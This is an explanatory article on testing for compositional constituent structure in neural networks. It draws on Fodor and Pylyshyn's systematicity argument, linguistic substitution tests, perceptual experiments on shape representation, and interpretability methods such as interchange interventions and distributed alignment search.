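# Substitution and Independent-Variation Tests for Compositional Structure in Neural Networks

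## What is constituent structure, and why look for it inside a neural network?

Substitution tests and independent-variation tests are two related methods for finding the parts of a representation. In a substitution test, a researcher replaces one supposed part and checks that the whole changes as predicted while the rest stays the same. In an independent-variation test, the researcher checks whether one part can change while another stays the same. Linguists and vision scientists use such tests to study the mind, whose representations nobody can inspect directly. In artificial neural networks, the programs behind current language models and image-recognition systems, researchers can read every number and overwrite any of them during a computation. They still struggle to tell what the numbers represent, or whether they form meaningful parts, because a network develops its internal code through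 training rather than following an engineer's design.

### Representations and their parts

A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses as a source of that information. Its content is what it is about. The content of the thought that Ida loves Una is the state of affairs in which Ida loves Una, and the thought is true if and only if she does. A constituent is a part of a representation that is itself a representation and contributes its content to the whole. In the sentence "Ida loves Una", the word "Ida" is a constituent because it refers to Ida and the sentence is about her partly for that reason. The string "da lo" is also part of the written sentence, but it is not a constituent because it represents nothing.

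Someone looking at a red square has a visual state with content about a color and a shape. That state may have one constituent for red and another for square, so that the first could change to blue without changing the second, or it may have no such parts. *The Best Game in Town*, by Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, defends the idea that thought has a language-like format, and it compares a sentence about a pink square with a picture of one. A writer can delete the word "square" from the sentence and keep the other words. In the picture, the same patch represents both the color and the shape, so nobody can erase one without the other. A representation can therefore be about two properties without having a separate part for each.

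A representation is compositional when its content depends wholly on the contents of its constituents and the way they combine. The philosopher Kevin Lande, in *Compositionality in perception* (2024), turns this standard definition into three questions:

1. What are the elementary constituents?
2. In what way do they combine?
3. How does the content of the whole follow from the contents of the constituents, given that combination?

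For "Ida loves Una" the answers are easy. The constituents are the three words, they combine as subject, verb and object, and the sentence is true when the person the subject names loves the person the object names. For vision the answers are less obvious and often unlike those for language. For example, Lande reports a hypothesis that the visual system represents the orientation of a surface in depth by combining representations of its slant and tilt, neither of which is a spatial part of the surface. He also stresses that the claim "this system is compositional" makes no particular predictions without definite answers to the three questions.

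A system can also lack compositional structure, and Lande describes several forms this might take. A representation might be a template, a label for one specific stimulus that shares no parts with any other label. It might be a "blob", a point in a space of similarities where no axis is special. Or it might be spread across many units that individually represent nothing. The last two descriptions would fit a neural network's internal representations well, which is one reason to test for constituents rather than assume them.

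### What a network holds inside

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights learned in training, adds up the products, usually applies a simple function to the sums, and passes the result to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is called an activation vector, and each number in it is the activation of one unit, or neuron. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has an activation vector for each token at each layer. A vector of *n* numbers marks a point in *n*-dimensional space, and in large models *n* is in the thousands.

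A direction in this space is a fixed vector of length one. The inner product measures how far an activation extends along a direction. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. For the activation (5, 10, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), this gives 3 + 8 + 0 = 11. A subspace contains every vector made by scaling and adding a few chosen directions, as two directions in a room span a plane. Constituents in a network might occupy separate subspaces. If a network kept color in one subspace and shape in another, changing the activation within the first would change the color but not the shape.

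Researchers speak of directions and subspaces because single neurons are often a poor guide. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, remark how convenient it would be if each neuron responded to one clean feature, such as the color red. A more cautious idea is the linear representation hypothesis, which Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write as a weighted sum:

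x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Here x is the activation vector, each v is the direction for one feature, and each a is that feature's strength on the current input. There may be more features than dimensions, which is called superposition. If only a few features are active at once and the directions are nearly perpendicular, the inner product of x with a feature's direction is still roughly that feature's strength.

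Two tools for finding such directions are common in this literature. One is the linear probe, which requires labeled data. The researcher collects activations for sentences with, say, singular and plural subjects, and fits one direction and a threshold that separate the two groups. A successful probe shows that a simple readout can recover the information, but not that the network uses it. Wattenberg and Viégas also note that a probe can easily pick up a spurious or redundant correlation. A successful probe therefore does not establish a representation by the definition above.

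A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that researchers train, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They hope that each direction will have a recognizable meaning. Scale is one reason to take activations apart this way. Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations* that understanding networks requires splitting their representations into independent components, because the number of possible states grows too fast with the number of dimensions for anyone to study the representations whole.

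### Sums and conjunctions

A list of features, however accurate, can leave out structure. Suppose a network encodes a sentence by adding the vectors of its words, and that the vectors are these:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| cats | (2, 0, 1) |
| chase | (1, 1, 0) |
| dogs | (0, 3, 1) |

"Cats chase dogs" and "Dogs chase cats" both come out as (3, 4, 2), because addition gives the same result in any order. A later layer that receives only this sum cannot recover who chases whom. Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate the same limitation with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck.

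Vision has its own version of the difficulty, the binding problem. Binding means recording which feature goes with which object, or which element (the filler) goes with which position in a structure (the role). *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (2015) describes a simple system with one feature each for square, triangle, top and bottom. A single object activates two features, so its shape and position are unambiguous. But a square above a triangle activates all four, and so does a triangle above a square. Lande's first question can be answered for this system, since its constituents are easy to identify, but its way of combining them is too limited to represent which shape is on top.

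One way to avoid mixing up features is a conjunctive code, which stores each combination as its own unit, with one for square-on-top, another for square-at-bottom, and so on. But this takes many more units. With ten colors, ten shapes, ten sizes and ten positions, a code with separate features needs 40 units, while a code with one unit per combination needs 10,000. The gap is wider for language, where 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs are only 1,100 words but form 100 million noun-verb-noun sentences. A purely conjunctive code also has no parts to substitute. The units for "red square" and "red circle" share no part that stands for red, so one cannot change the shape and keep the color, only switch to a different unit.

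Some schemes fall between the plain sum and the full conjunctive code by marking each filler with its role before adding. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a family of these in which the pair (x, y) becomes Ax + By, where A and B are different matrices, each a fixed way of transforming a vector. In the example above, suppose we leave the subject's and verb's vectors unchanged and reverse the order of the entries in the object's vector. "Cats chase dogs" becomes (2, 0, 1) + (1, 1, 0) + (1, 3, 0) = (4, 4, 1), and "dogs chase cats" becomes (0, 3, 1) + (1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 2) = (2, 4, 3), so the two sentences now have different vectors. Tensor products also mark each filler with its role, by multiplying a vector for the filler by a vector for the role.

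These schemes make it harder to tell the two kinds of code apart from outside. In the last example, "dogs" has one vector as subject and another as object. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a sparse autoencoder would probably list the two as separate features, which they call echoes of one another. The code is compositional because the same transformation links the two vectors for every noun. The list of features doesn't show that transformation, so a reader might conclude that the network stores "dogs-as-subject" and "dogs-as-object" as unrelated items.

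### The argument from systematicity

The best-known argument for constituents in the mind comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn criticize connectionism, the program of modeling cognition with neural networks made of simple units. Their premise is that people who have one mental capacity also have related ones. For example, any native English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity, and they contrast it with learning a language from a giant phrase book, where a person could memorize any entry without the others.

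Constituents would explain the pattern. If both sentences contain the same words in the same kind of arrangement, and each word contributes about the same content to both, then anyone who has mastered the words and the arrangement can handle either sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend this reasoning to thoughts. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the two mental representations must share their parts. A network with a separate node for each thought doesn't explain this, because its design would allow it to have either node without the other.

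Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that features that include the role, such as John-as-subject, loves and Mary-as-object, still fail to distinguish some beliefs. The belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally would activate exactly the same features as the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Finer features, such as being the agent of a hating of Sally, would separate the two, but then the number of basic features approaches the number of sentences in the language, and the result is a conjunctive code. Spreading each representation over many neurons doesn't help either. On their account, a state has constituent structure only if its parts have content of their own, and the parts of a pattern over a thousand neurons may have no such content.

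The argument has drawn several objections. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had often tried to build structured representations into networks, so the two camps could not be divided over structure itself. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts an objection from the philosopher Ken Aizawa, who argued that compositionality does not entail systematicity. A system might build "John loves Mary" out of parts and yet have a grammar that never allows "Mary" to come first. Aizawa's objection seems logically correct, and it leaves constituents as a good explanation of systematic capacities but not a guarantee of them.

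Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could implement a symbol-processing machine, and such a network would have constituents. They objected only that it would then describe the machinery beneath the mind and not the mind itself. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) quotes their view that the network's inner states would then be "irrelevant for psychological theory". But those states are what we need to study to learn how a particular trained network works. Since networks can have constituents in principle, whether training has produced them in a given network is an empirical question.

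### Why correct behavior does not settle it

Testing whether a network handles new combinations correctly cannot settle whether it has constituent structure. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, distinguish systematic behavior from systematic representation. They observe that Fodor and Pylyshyn argued about representation, while most tests of networks measure behavior. People also dispute the results of these tests. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found that a model whose developers had presented it as matching human systematicity struggled with rules only slightly outside its training data.

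Both success and failure on these tests are ambiguous. A table that stored the right response to each of the 100 million sentences above would pass every test drawn from them without a single reusable part. Less extreme shortcuts occur in practice, and Vegner and colleagues cite work showing that simple modeling tricks are enough to score well on a popular benchmark of new command combinations. A network may also fail despite forming well-structured representations in one layer, because a later component does not process them according to that structure, much as a distracted child may fail a task they are able to do.

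Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that a system that passes a well-designed behavioral test must have structured representations. Vegner and colleagues add that a network that passed without them would overturn their 1988 argument. To find out whether such a network exists, researchers have to examine the representations themselves.

Lande suggests that the tests vision scientists use on people could also be applied to deep networks. These tests rest on principles such as the idea that a constituent can stay the same while its neighbors change. Networks are in one way easier to test, because an experimenter can alter their activations directly, while a psychologist must work through stimuli and responses. But an activation vector isn't visibly divided into parts, so the experimenter has to decide which subspace to treat as a part before replacing it. Can these tests still show whether a trained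 network's representations have constituents?

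## How do cognitive scientists work out the parts of a mental representation?

Linguists have a simple test for whether a string of words forms a unit within a sentence. They replace the string with a stand-in word, such as "she", "it" or "did", and check that the result is still a sentence and that the other words still mean what they meant before. Linguists call these stand-ins pro-forms, and pronouns are the most familiar kind. For the sentence "The girl from Leeds lost the red umbrella", the test gives these results (an asterisk marks a string that isn't English):

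| String | Pro-form | Result | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the girl from Leeds | she | She lost the red umbrella | yes |
| the red umbrella | it | The girl from Leeds lost it | yes |
| lost the red umbrella | did | The girl from Leeds did | yes |
| the girl | she | *She from Leeds lost the red umbrella | no |
| Leeds lost | none fits | | no |

The string "the girl" fails here, but it would pass in the shorter sentence "The girl lost the red umbrella". Whether a string is a constituent therefore depends on the sentence around it.

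A meaningful part of a sentence can fail the test. "Red" fails because English has no pro-form for an adjective in front of a noun, yet it clearly adds meaning to the sentence. But other adjectives can replace "red", and putting "blue" or "torn" in its place changes only the description of the umbrella.

### Classes of expressions that can replace one another

The American linguist Zellig Harris turned this broader kind of replacement into a method for describing whole languages. Harris (1946), in *From morpheme to utterance*, presents it as no more than a written form of the "techniques of substitution which every linguist uses". He groups words that can replace one another into classes, such as N for nouns, A for adjectives, V for verbs, D for words like "very" and T for words like "the". He then writes an equation whenever a sequence of classes can replace a single one. A N = N means that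 "good boy" can replace "boy", and D A = A means that "very young" can replace "young". Because T A N = N, the basic pattern N V also covers "The old order changeth", where "The old order" takes the place of a single noun.

The classes are approximate and depend partly on the linguist's choices. "Poem" and "house" both belong to N, though they don't occur in all the same surroundings, since we write poems and wire houses. Words such as "cover", "note" and "find" occur both as nouns and as verbs. A linguist can put them in both classes, give them a class of their own, or treat the noun and the verb as different words, and Harris thinks any of these will do. The linguist also has to decide which surroundings count. Harris bases classes on whether a word can take "-ing" rather than "un-", because the "-ing" classes are more useful in the rest of the grammar.

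A substitution can also produce a well-formed sentence when the words replaced aren't a constituent, so a well-formed result is not enough to pass the test. Harris mentions replacing "know John" with "certainly". This turns "I know John was in" into "I certainly was in". But "know John" isn't a unit in the original, where the speaker knows that John was in. The replacement changes who was in, so the remaining words no longer contribute what they did before.

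Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, defines an element's distribution as the sum of all its environments. An environment consists of the other elements that occur with it in an utterance, each in its position. Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, reads Harris as using distributions to establish both the basic units of a language and the relations between them. The method also works inside words. Harris doubts that the meaning of "persist" could tell us whether it has one part or two. But each half of the word can change while the other stays the same. "Consist" and "resist" keep "-sist", and "pertain" keeps "per-".

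Harris thinks the structure really exists in the language, as much as any scientific structure exists in the data it describes. Whether it also exists in the speakers is a separate question, which needs its own evidence, such as association tests, slips of the tongue and newly coined words. Even a new word may mislead, because someone who coins "analyticity" on the pattern of "periodic" and "periodicity" may have noticed the pattern only when they needed the word. Harris adds that several descriptions of one language may be equally adequate. If so, knowing which expressions can replace which would not be enough to determine which description, if any, matches what speakers have in their heads.

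### From words to mental states

In *Mental structures*, Lande (2020) applies the idea of distribution to mental states. The distributional properties of a mental state are the ways in which states of its type can, cannot or must occur together with other states in the same system. Examples include whether you can see the exact shape of a maple leaf without also seeing how each of its lobes curves, and whether you can see the same shape in a different color. Lande argues that a state's constituents, and the way they combine, normally determine its distributional properties, so these properties are evidence about the constituents.

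In his later paper on perception, Lande identifies three principles that vision scientists rely on, often without stating them:

1. A representation can occur only if its constituents occur.
2. Distinct constituents are conditionally independent, given that they belong to the same representation. One can stay the same while the others vary or give way to substitutes.
3. The rules of combination determine which representations are possible, depending on how the constituents relate to one another.

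All three principles are defeasible, meaning that they hold other things being equal and a researcher can sometimes explain away an apparent exception. (The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin are stricter about the principle that a whole requires its constituents, which they make part of the definition of a classical constituent.) Each principle leads to a different kind of experiment. If a shape representation has edge representations as constituents, disturbing the edges should disturb the shape. If the thumb has its own constituent in the representation of a hand, people should represent the thumb the same way whatever the other fingers look like. And if an arrangement breaks the rules of combination, people should be unable to see it as a whole.

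### Edges or curves?

For example, psychologists have proposed specific, competing hypotheses about how the visual system represents outlines. One is that it represents an outline as a chain of short edges, each with a position and an orientation. Another is that it represents the outline as a series of curved segments, the bumps and dents. Any real outline has both edges and curves, so we can't determine which the visual system uses from the outline alone.

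In Nicholas Baker and Philip Kellman's 2018 experiments, people could still tell shapes apart when the local edges varied, as long as the overall curvature survived. Lande cites these experiments, among others, against the prediction that scrambling the local edges should make a shape harder to recognize, which would follow if edges were the constituents of shape representations. In Baker and Kellman's words, shape representations may be "derived from, but do not consist of" representations of edges or points.

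Habak, Wilkinson and colleagues (2004), in a study Lande describes, interfered with curvature directly by using masks, which are stimuli that make similar ones nearby harder to see. They showed people a target outline between a smaller and a larger outline, which served as masks, and asked whether the target differed from a perfect circle. The masks made the task harder when their bumps and dents lined up with the target's, and the size of this effect depended on how pronounced the curves were. When the curves didn't line up, people did as well as they did without masks. Changing the masks' brightness or the orientation of their smallest fragments made little difference. Even masks made of tiny strokes at right angles to the target's contour had the same effect, as long as their overall curves matched the target's.

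Lande argues that curvature is a constituent of the shape representation and not only a cue to shape, as a wet street is a cue that it has rained. Cues and constituents, on this account, produce different patterns of results. There is usually more than one route to a perception, so any single cue may be enough to produce it but none is necessary. In these experiments, people could use various local features to see the shape, but they could not see it in any condition where they were unable to see its curves. Other researchers found a similar dependence on curvature when people saw shapes in patterns of dots or through motion.

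The dependence also has to be specific. A blindfold stops people from seeing any shape, so its effect doesn't show what the representation of a particular shape contains. The masks are informative because they interfere with particular curves and with the shapes that have those curves. Brain recordings support the same conclusion. Lande cites evidence that groups of neurons in visual areas V4 and IT respond to particular curvatures at particular positions relative to the center of an outline, and that differences in their combined activity predict differences in the shapes people perceive.

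### One part or two?

The masking experiments suggest that shape representations contain information about curvature, but they don't show how many constituents encode it. To find out, psychologists check whether one feature can vary while another stays the same.

Wendell Garner pioneered a widely used method for working out the parts of a mental representation, the speeded classification task. Suppose people have to sort rectangles by their proportions as fast as they can. In the baseline condition, the rectangles' color stays constant. In the filtering condition, it changes at random from trial to trial, and people have to ignore it. If they are slower or less accurate in the filtering condition, psychologists call the effect Garner interference and the two dimensions integral. The brightness and saturation of a single patch of color are a standard example of integral dimensions. If performance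 doesn't suffer, psychologists call the dimensions separable.

Random changes in a feature make a person's representation of it noisy, and so less reliable. If the same elementary representation carried both color and proportions, noise in the color would also make judgments of proportions less accurate. So if the representation of color can become noisy while judgments of proportions stay accurate, the two features must have distinct representations.

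Elena Gheorghiu and Frederick Kingdom (2007) used adaptation to test whether people represent a curve's width and height separately. After people stare at a curve, the next one they see looks different. A gently curved outline can look like a circle after a strongly curved one. Gheorghiu and Kingdom had people adapt to wavy lines and then judge a target line. Adapting lines that differed only in the width of their curves changed the target's perceived width but not its perceived height, and lines that differed only in height changed only its perceived height.

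The adaptation result is hard to explain unless the visual system represents width and height separately at some stage. If it stored only the ratio of height to width, a curve 2 cm high and 4 cm wide would have the same value, 0.5, as a curve 3 cm high and 6 cm wide. Adaptation might shift that value to 0.6, but it could not leave height unaffected, because height would not be stored separately. The result is also strong evidence because adaptation to either dimension leaves the other unaffected.

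Similar experiments suggest that separate constituents represent different stretches of an outline. Masking a curve at one position, or adapting to it, doesn't have the same effect on an equally curved segment elsewhere. Elan Barenholtz and Jacob Feldman (2003) showed people peanut-shaped figures with two small marks on the outline and asked whether the marks were identical. People were faster and more accurate when both marks were on the same lobe than when they were on different lobes, even though the marks were equally far apart. If each lobe has its own representation, a comparison across lobes has two sources of noise instead of one.

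Elias Cohen and Manish Singh (2007) found that people are more sensitive to changes in the bumps of an outline, the segments between two deep indentations, than to changes in other segments. Lande takes this as evidence that each bump has its own constituent in the representation. His inference depends heavily on the assumption that a response based on one unit of a representation is more sensitive than a response based on several. People might also be more sensitive to bumps because bumps attract more attention, even if the visual system divides the outline in another way. The evidence that width and height are represented separately doesn't rely on comparing sensitivity, since it comes from one feature changing while the other stays the same.

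### Why dependence proves less than independence

Lande thinks the only plausible explanation for two features varying independently is that they have distinct representations. Features that vary together may also have distinct representations, because distinct constituents can constrain each other when they have to fit into the same whole.

In a demonstration by the psychologist Fred Attneave, you can see an equilateral triangle as pointing toward any of its three corners. But if you see several such triangles as a group, they all have to point in parallel directions, and when one seems to change direction, the rest change with it. Stephen Palmer argued in 1980 that a single representation of the group's direction can't fully explain this, because the group's direction doesn't always account for the directions in which people see the individual triangles. If he is right, each triangle has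 its own representation, but those representations can combine into a group only if they represent parallel directions.

This is why Lande calls constituents conditionally independent. For example, the orientation of one segment of a smooth outline limits the orientation of the next, which is unlikely to turn off at a right angle, but each can vary more or less freely within the remaining range. A researcher who expected complete independence would wrongly conclude that the outline had no parts. Garner interference also needs careful interpretation, because it might come from one shared representation or from two that constrain each other.

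### Roles and their fillers

The parts discussed so far have been features or segments, but in a sentence the position of each part also matters. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues define role-filler independence to mean that a role stays the same whatever fills it, and a filler stays the same whatever role it has. The role of agent is the same in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and John is the same constituent whether he is the agent or the patient, the one acted upon. Having discrete constituents isn't enough for this kind of independence. An unordered set has separate members but no roles, and a system could have separate parts whose identity shifts with their neighbors, so that "green" made a different contribution in "green apple" and "green pen". Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also argue that tensor products, which combine a filler and its role by multiplication, lack role-filler independence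 because the original elements don't keep their identity in the product.

People seem to take in roles automatically when they see one person act on another. Alon Hafri, John Trueswell and Brent Strickland (2018) showed people a stream of photographs of such actions. In one, someone in blue might kick someone in red, and in the next, red might push blue. People only had to report where a particular person was, say the one in blue. They were slower when that person's role had just changed, for example from kicker to the one being pushed, even though the task didn't require them to notice who did what to whom.

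This switching cost is good evidence that people represent the roles, but weaker evidence that they represent the role and the person with separate constituents. A conjunctive code, which might have one unit for blue-as-agent and another for blue-as-patient, would also have to switch units when the role changed. Ruling this out would require evidence that the same representation can be used in different pairings.

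Research on object files comes closer. An object file is a temporary representation that the visual system uses to follow a moving object and store some of its features. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues review several ways in which these features can be separated from each other and from the object. People forget an object's color and its orientation independently. They may remember whether a book was open or closed but not what color it was. They can keep following an object while its features change, or even after forgetting them. They also swap features between objects. When people watch two moving objects that each briefly displayed a number, they may attribute one object's number to the other if the objects pass close together. A purely conjunctive code wouldn't explain these swaps, because a feature that moves to the wrong object must be able to keep its identity outside its original pairing.

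Even so, the parts of an object file can't replace one another as freely as words can. Nouns with very different meanings can fill the same gap, as in Lande's example "Ida loves [Una / aleph-null / the weather]", where aleph-null is an infinite number. Lande draws on a proposal by E. J. Green and Jake Quilty-Dunn that an object file has feature-specific slots, roughly one each for shape, orientation, size and so on. On this proposal, one shape can replace another, but a shape can't go into the orientation slot. "Rectangular" and "upright" can fill the same position in an English sentence because both are adjectives, but they would belong to different slots in an object file. A failed substitution may therefore only mean that the replacement was of the wrong type, so an experimenter needs some idea of the slots before choosing what to swap.

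### Which combinations are possible?

The principle about rules of combination supports a further test. A proposed set of rules should allow every representation that people can form (otherwise it under-generates) and exclude those they can't (otherwise it over-generates).

David Field, Anthony Hayes and Robert Hess (1993) studied how people pick out a contour from a clutter of short line fragments. Most of the fragments had random positions and orientations, while a few of them lay along a path. People could see the path as a continuous contour only when its fragments were close enough together and well enough aligned. The model that came out of this work, the association field, gives approximate limits:

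- Neighboring fragments may differ in orientation by no more than 60 degrees.
- The gap between them may be no more than about seven times the length of a fragment.
- They must lie roughly along a smooth curve that doesn't change the direction of its bend.

Psychologists call this preference for smooth paths good continuation. Later studies found that a person's task can influence which fragments they join in a crowded scene, but the contours they see still fall within or near the range of good continuation. Lande therefore treats these limits as rules about which contour representations can exist, not just which would be accurate. Someone who is told that two scattered fragments belong to the same contour can believe it without being able to see them as one.

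A structure can also be permissible without having a coherent interpretation. Lande (2023), in *Pictorial syntax*, illustrates this with a small grammar for line drawings of blocks. The grammar requires every line to meet other lines at both ends, which rules out drawings with a loose line. The drawing of an impossible fork, which has more prongs at the tips than at the base, obeys that rule. But it depicts no possible scene, and the grammar can't assign it any content, because a single line would have to represent two kinds of edge at once.

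### Explaining a failed test

People may be unable to form a representation for reasons other than the rules of combination. Lande points to two common ones, the limits of the sense organs and a shortage of time, attention or memory. For example, we can't see ultraviolet light because of the receptors in our eyes, not because of a rule about combining color representations.

A dispute about impossible objects shows how easily such limits can be mistaken for a rule. Daniel Schacter, Lynn Cooper and colleagues (1991) showed people outline drawings of three-dimensional objects, some of them geometrically impossible. Later they showed the drawings again and asked whether each object was possible. Having seen a drawing before helped people judge the possible objects but not the impossible ones. The researchers concluded that the visual system could represent the parts of an impossible object but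 couldn't combine them into a whole.

Marisa Carrasco and John Seamon (1996) suspected that the difference between possible and impossible objects came from the complexity of the drawings. When they controlled for complexity, measured both objectively (by the number of corners, for example) and by how complex people said the drawings looked, the difference disappeared. Drawings of impossible objects helped later responses as much as drawings of possible ones. The most complex figures may have shown no benefit because people lacked the time and resources to encode them, so the earlier difference probably reflected a limit on processing rather than a rule of combination.

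A task may also use only some of a representation's constituents. Someone looking for a red object among green ones might need to read out only color. A researcher who ran only that experiment might wrongly conclude that the representation didn't contain shape. Lande recommends using a variety of tasks, or methods that depend as little as possible on what later processes do with the representation.

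### Structure is not assembly

Lande argues that a mental representation can be compositional even if the mind didn't build it by making each part and then joining the parts. A human body has limbs as parts, but nobody made the limbs separately and then attached them. Similarly, the visual system might form a rough representation of a whole scene and then refine its parts, or the context might influence how it represents each part. A claim about constituents describes the finished representation, which several processes could have produced.

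The psychologist John Anderson argued in 1978 that claims about the structure of a mental representation are "impossible to evaluate unless one specifies the processes" that operate on it. An experimenter observes only stimuli and responses. Each response depends on both the representation and the processes that use it, so a theory with a different representation could make the same predictions if its processes compensated for the difference.

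Lande answers that this is true of simple records of which response follows which stimulus, but that distributional evidence is richer because it involves comparing performance across conditions, such as adapting to width and adapting to height. Gheorghiu and Kingdom took no position on how adaptation works. They needed to assume only that adapting to a feature affects how people later form the same representation of it. On that assumption, Lande says, no process under serious consideration could produce the observed pattern from a single representation of the ratio. This reply works well against the rival theories that psychologists have proposed, but it can't exclude one that nobody has thought of, and researchers can't directly inspect the representations in human subjects.

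Researchers can inspect the insides of artificial networks directly. Lande notes that many networks used as models of vision seem to lack compositional structure, but he thinks the same diagnostics might still reveal structure like that of biological vision. He also warns that a constituent at the psychological level need not correspond to a distinct cell or group of cells in the brain. How the two levels correspond is a further hypothesis that needs its own evidence, and he extends this point to computational models. So when a network fails a test, the experimenter may only have looked for the constituent in the wrong part of its activations.

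## How is a substitution test carried out inside a network?

Each of Lande's three principles suggests an operation on a network's activations. If a whole requires its constituents, removing the part of an activation that represents red should leave the network unable to represent a red square. If constituents can vary independently, replacing red with blue should turn a red square into a blue one. And if rules of combination limit what the network can represent, trying to put a shape where a color belongs should fail.

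Researchers can do these things far more exactly in a network than in a person. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out that a network is a completely closed system, so no unobserved influence can distort a result. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare methods for studying brains and networks, note that neurons may fire differently even in identical experiments, and that technical and ethical limits restrict what neuroscientists can observe or alter. A researcher who runs a network twice on the same input gets the same activations both times, unless they choose to add randomness. If they then change four numbers and the answer changes, those four numbers are the cause. (This requires access to the model's internals, which companies that offer a model only through an interface don't provide.)

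The researcher no longer has a list of candidate parts. A layer of 768 units has more than 10²³¹ possible groups of units, and infinitely many subspaces that don't line up with units. The Stanford AI Lab, in an introduction to these methods, calls the set of hypotheses to test "astronomically large". Researchers therefore usually start with a hypothesis about what the parts represent and then search for where they are, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where".

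### Removing a part

To remove part of an activation, researchers have to overwrite it, because the next layer needs a number in every position. Common replacements are zero, the average over many inputs, and random noise, and these can have different effects. Suppose a unit has the value 5 for red objects and 3 for blue ones, and the next layer treats anything below 4 as blue. Setting the unit to zero would make the next layer treat every object as blue. Setting it to the average, 4, comes closer to removing the color.

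If color has its own constituent, removing it should make color unavailable for every object and leave shape intact. In a conjunctive code, by contrast, removing the unit for red squares would affect red squares but not red circles. Neuroscientists use similar reasoning when they study brain damage. He et al. describe the double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one function but not another, and damage to a different region does the reverse. The reverse case matters because damage that impairs color but not shape may only mean color is easier to disrupt.

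Removal can also mislead, because a network might stop naming colors when the researcher has deleted something that color processing depends on rather than the representation of color itself. Replacement makes the more specific prediction that the network will switch from answering "red" to answering "blue".

### Replacing a part

An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, replaces part of a network's activation on one input with the corresponding part from another input. Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a network that adds three single-digit numbers, x, y and z. The network always gets the right answer, but it might do so in several ways. Their hypothesis is that it adds x and y at some location L1, keeps z at another location, L2, and then combines the two. They express this as a causal model, a small program whose steps anyone can follow:

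S = x + y  
w = z  
output = S + w

They then test whether L1 plays the part of S:

1. Run the causal model on a base input, (1, 2, 3). S is 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6). Now S is 9.
3. Run it on the base again, but set S to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12, which is the prediction for the network.
4. Run the network on the source and save its activations at L1.
5. Run the network on the base, overwrite its activations at L1 with the saved ones, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.
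6. Check whether the network's output is 12.

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis, but this pair of inputs can't establish it. Each number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so the output would be 12 if L1 carried any two of the numbers. The Stanford AI Lab happens to use a more informative pair, with (1, 3, 5) as the base:

| What L1 carries | Output for base (1, 2, 3) | Output for base (1, 3, 5) |
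|---|---|---|
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 9 |
| x | 9 | 12 |
| y | 9 | 11 |
| z | 9 | 10 |
| x and y | 12 | 14 |
| x and z | 12 | 13 |
| y and z | 12 | 12 |
| all three | 15 | 15 |

With the new base, only the hypothesis that L1 carries x and y predicts 14. Geiger and colleagues require the network to match the causal model for every pair of inputs, a million pairs in this example. If it does, and L2 passes the same test for w, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. This means, roughly, that each variable in the model has its own group of neurons, and that changing the variable affects the model's output in the same way that changing those neurons affects the network's output.

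Large networks rarely match a simple model perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses the same framework to describe many other methods for studying networks, including sparse autoencoders and methods that erase a concept from an activation.

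### Finding the part to replace

L1 in the example was a group of whole neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how looking only at whole neurons can hide a part that exists. Their example is a tiny network that receives two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden neurons, and each carries a mixture of the inputs:

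h₁ = 0.94x − 0.34y  
h₂ = 0.34x + 0.94y

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. For the input (0, 1), the activations are (−0.34, 0.94), which add up to 0.60, so the output is "false". For (1, 1), they are (0.60, 1.28), which add up to 1.88, so the output is "true".

Suppose a researcher thinks that h₁ stores x. They copy its value from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1). If h₁ does store x, both inputs should now be 1 and the network should answer "true". But the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false". The network does represent x separately from y, but it uses both neurons to do so. Adding (0.94, 0.34) to the activation changes x from 0 to 1 without changing y. In the run on (0, 1), this changes the activation from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28), which is the activation for (1, 1).

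Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such directions. DAS rotates the activation so that a candidate subspace lines up with some of the axes, swaps the values on those axes, and rotates the result back. In one formula:

h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

Here h_base and h_source are the network's activations on the two inputs, and h′ is the activation that replaces h_base. P projects a vector onto the subspace, keeping the part that lies within it and discarding the rest. h′ therefore matches the source inside the subspace and the base everywhere else.

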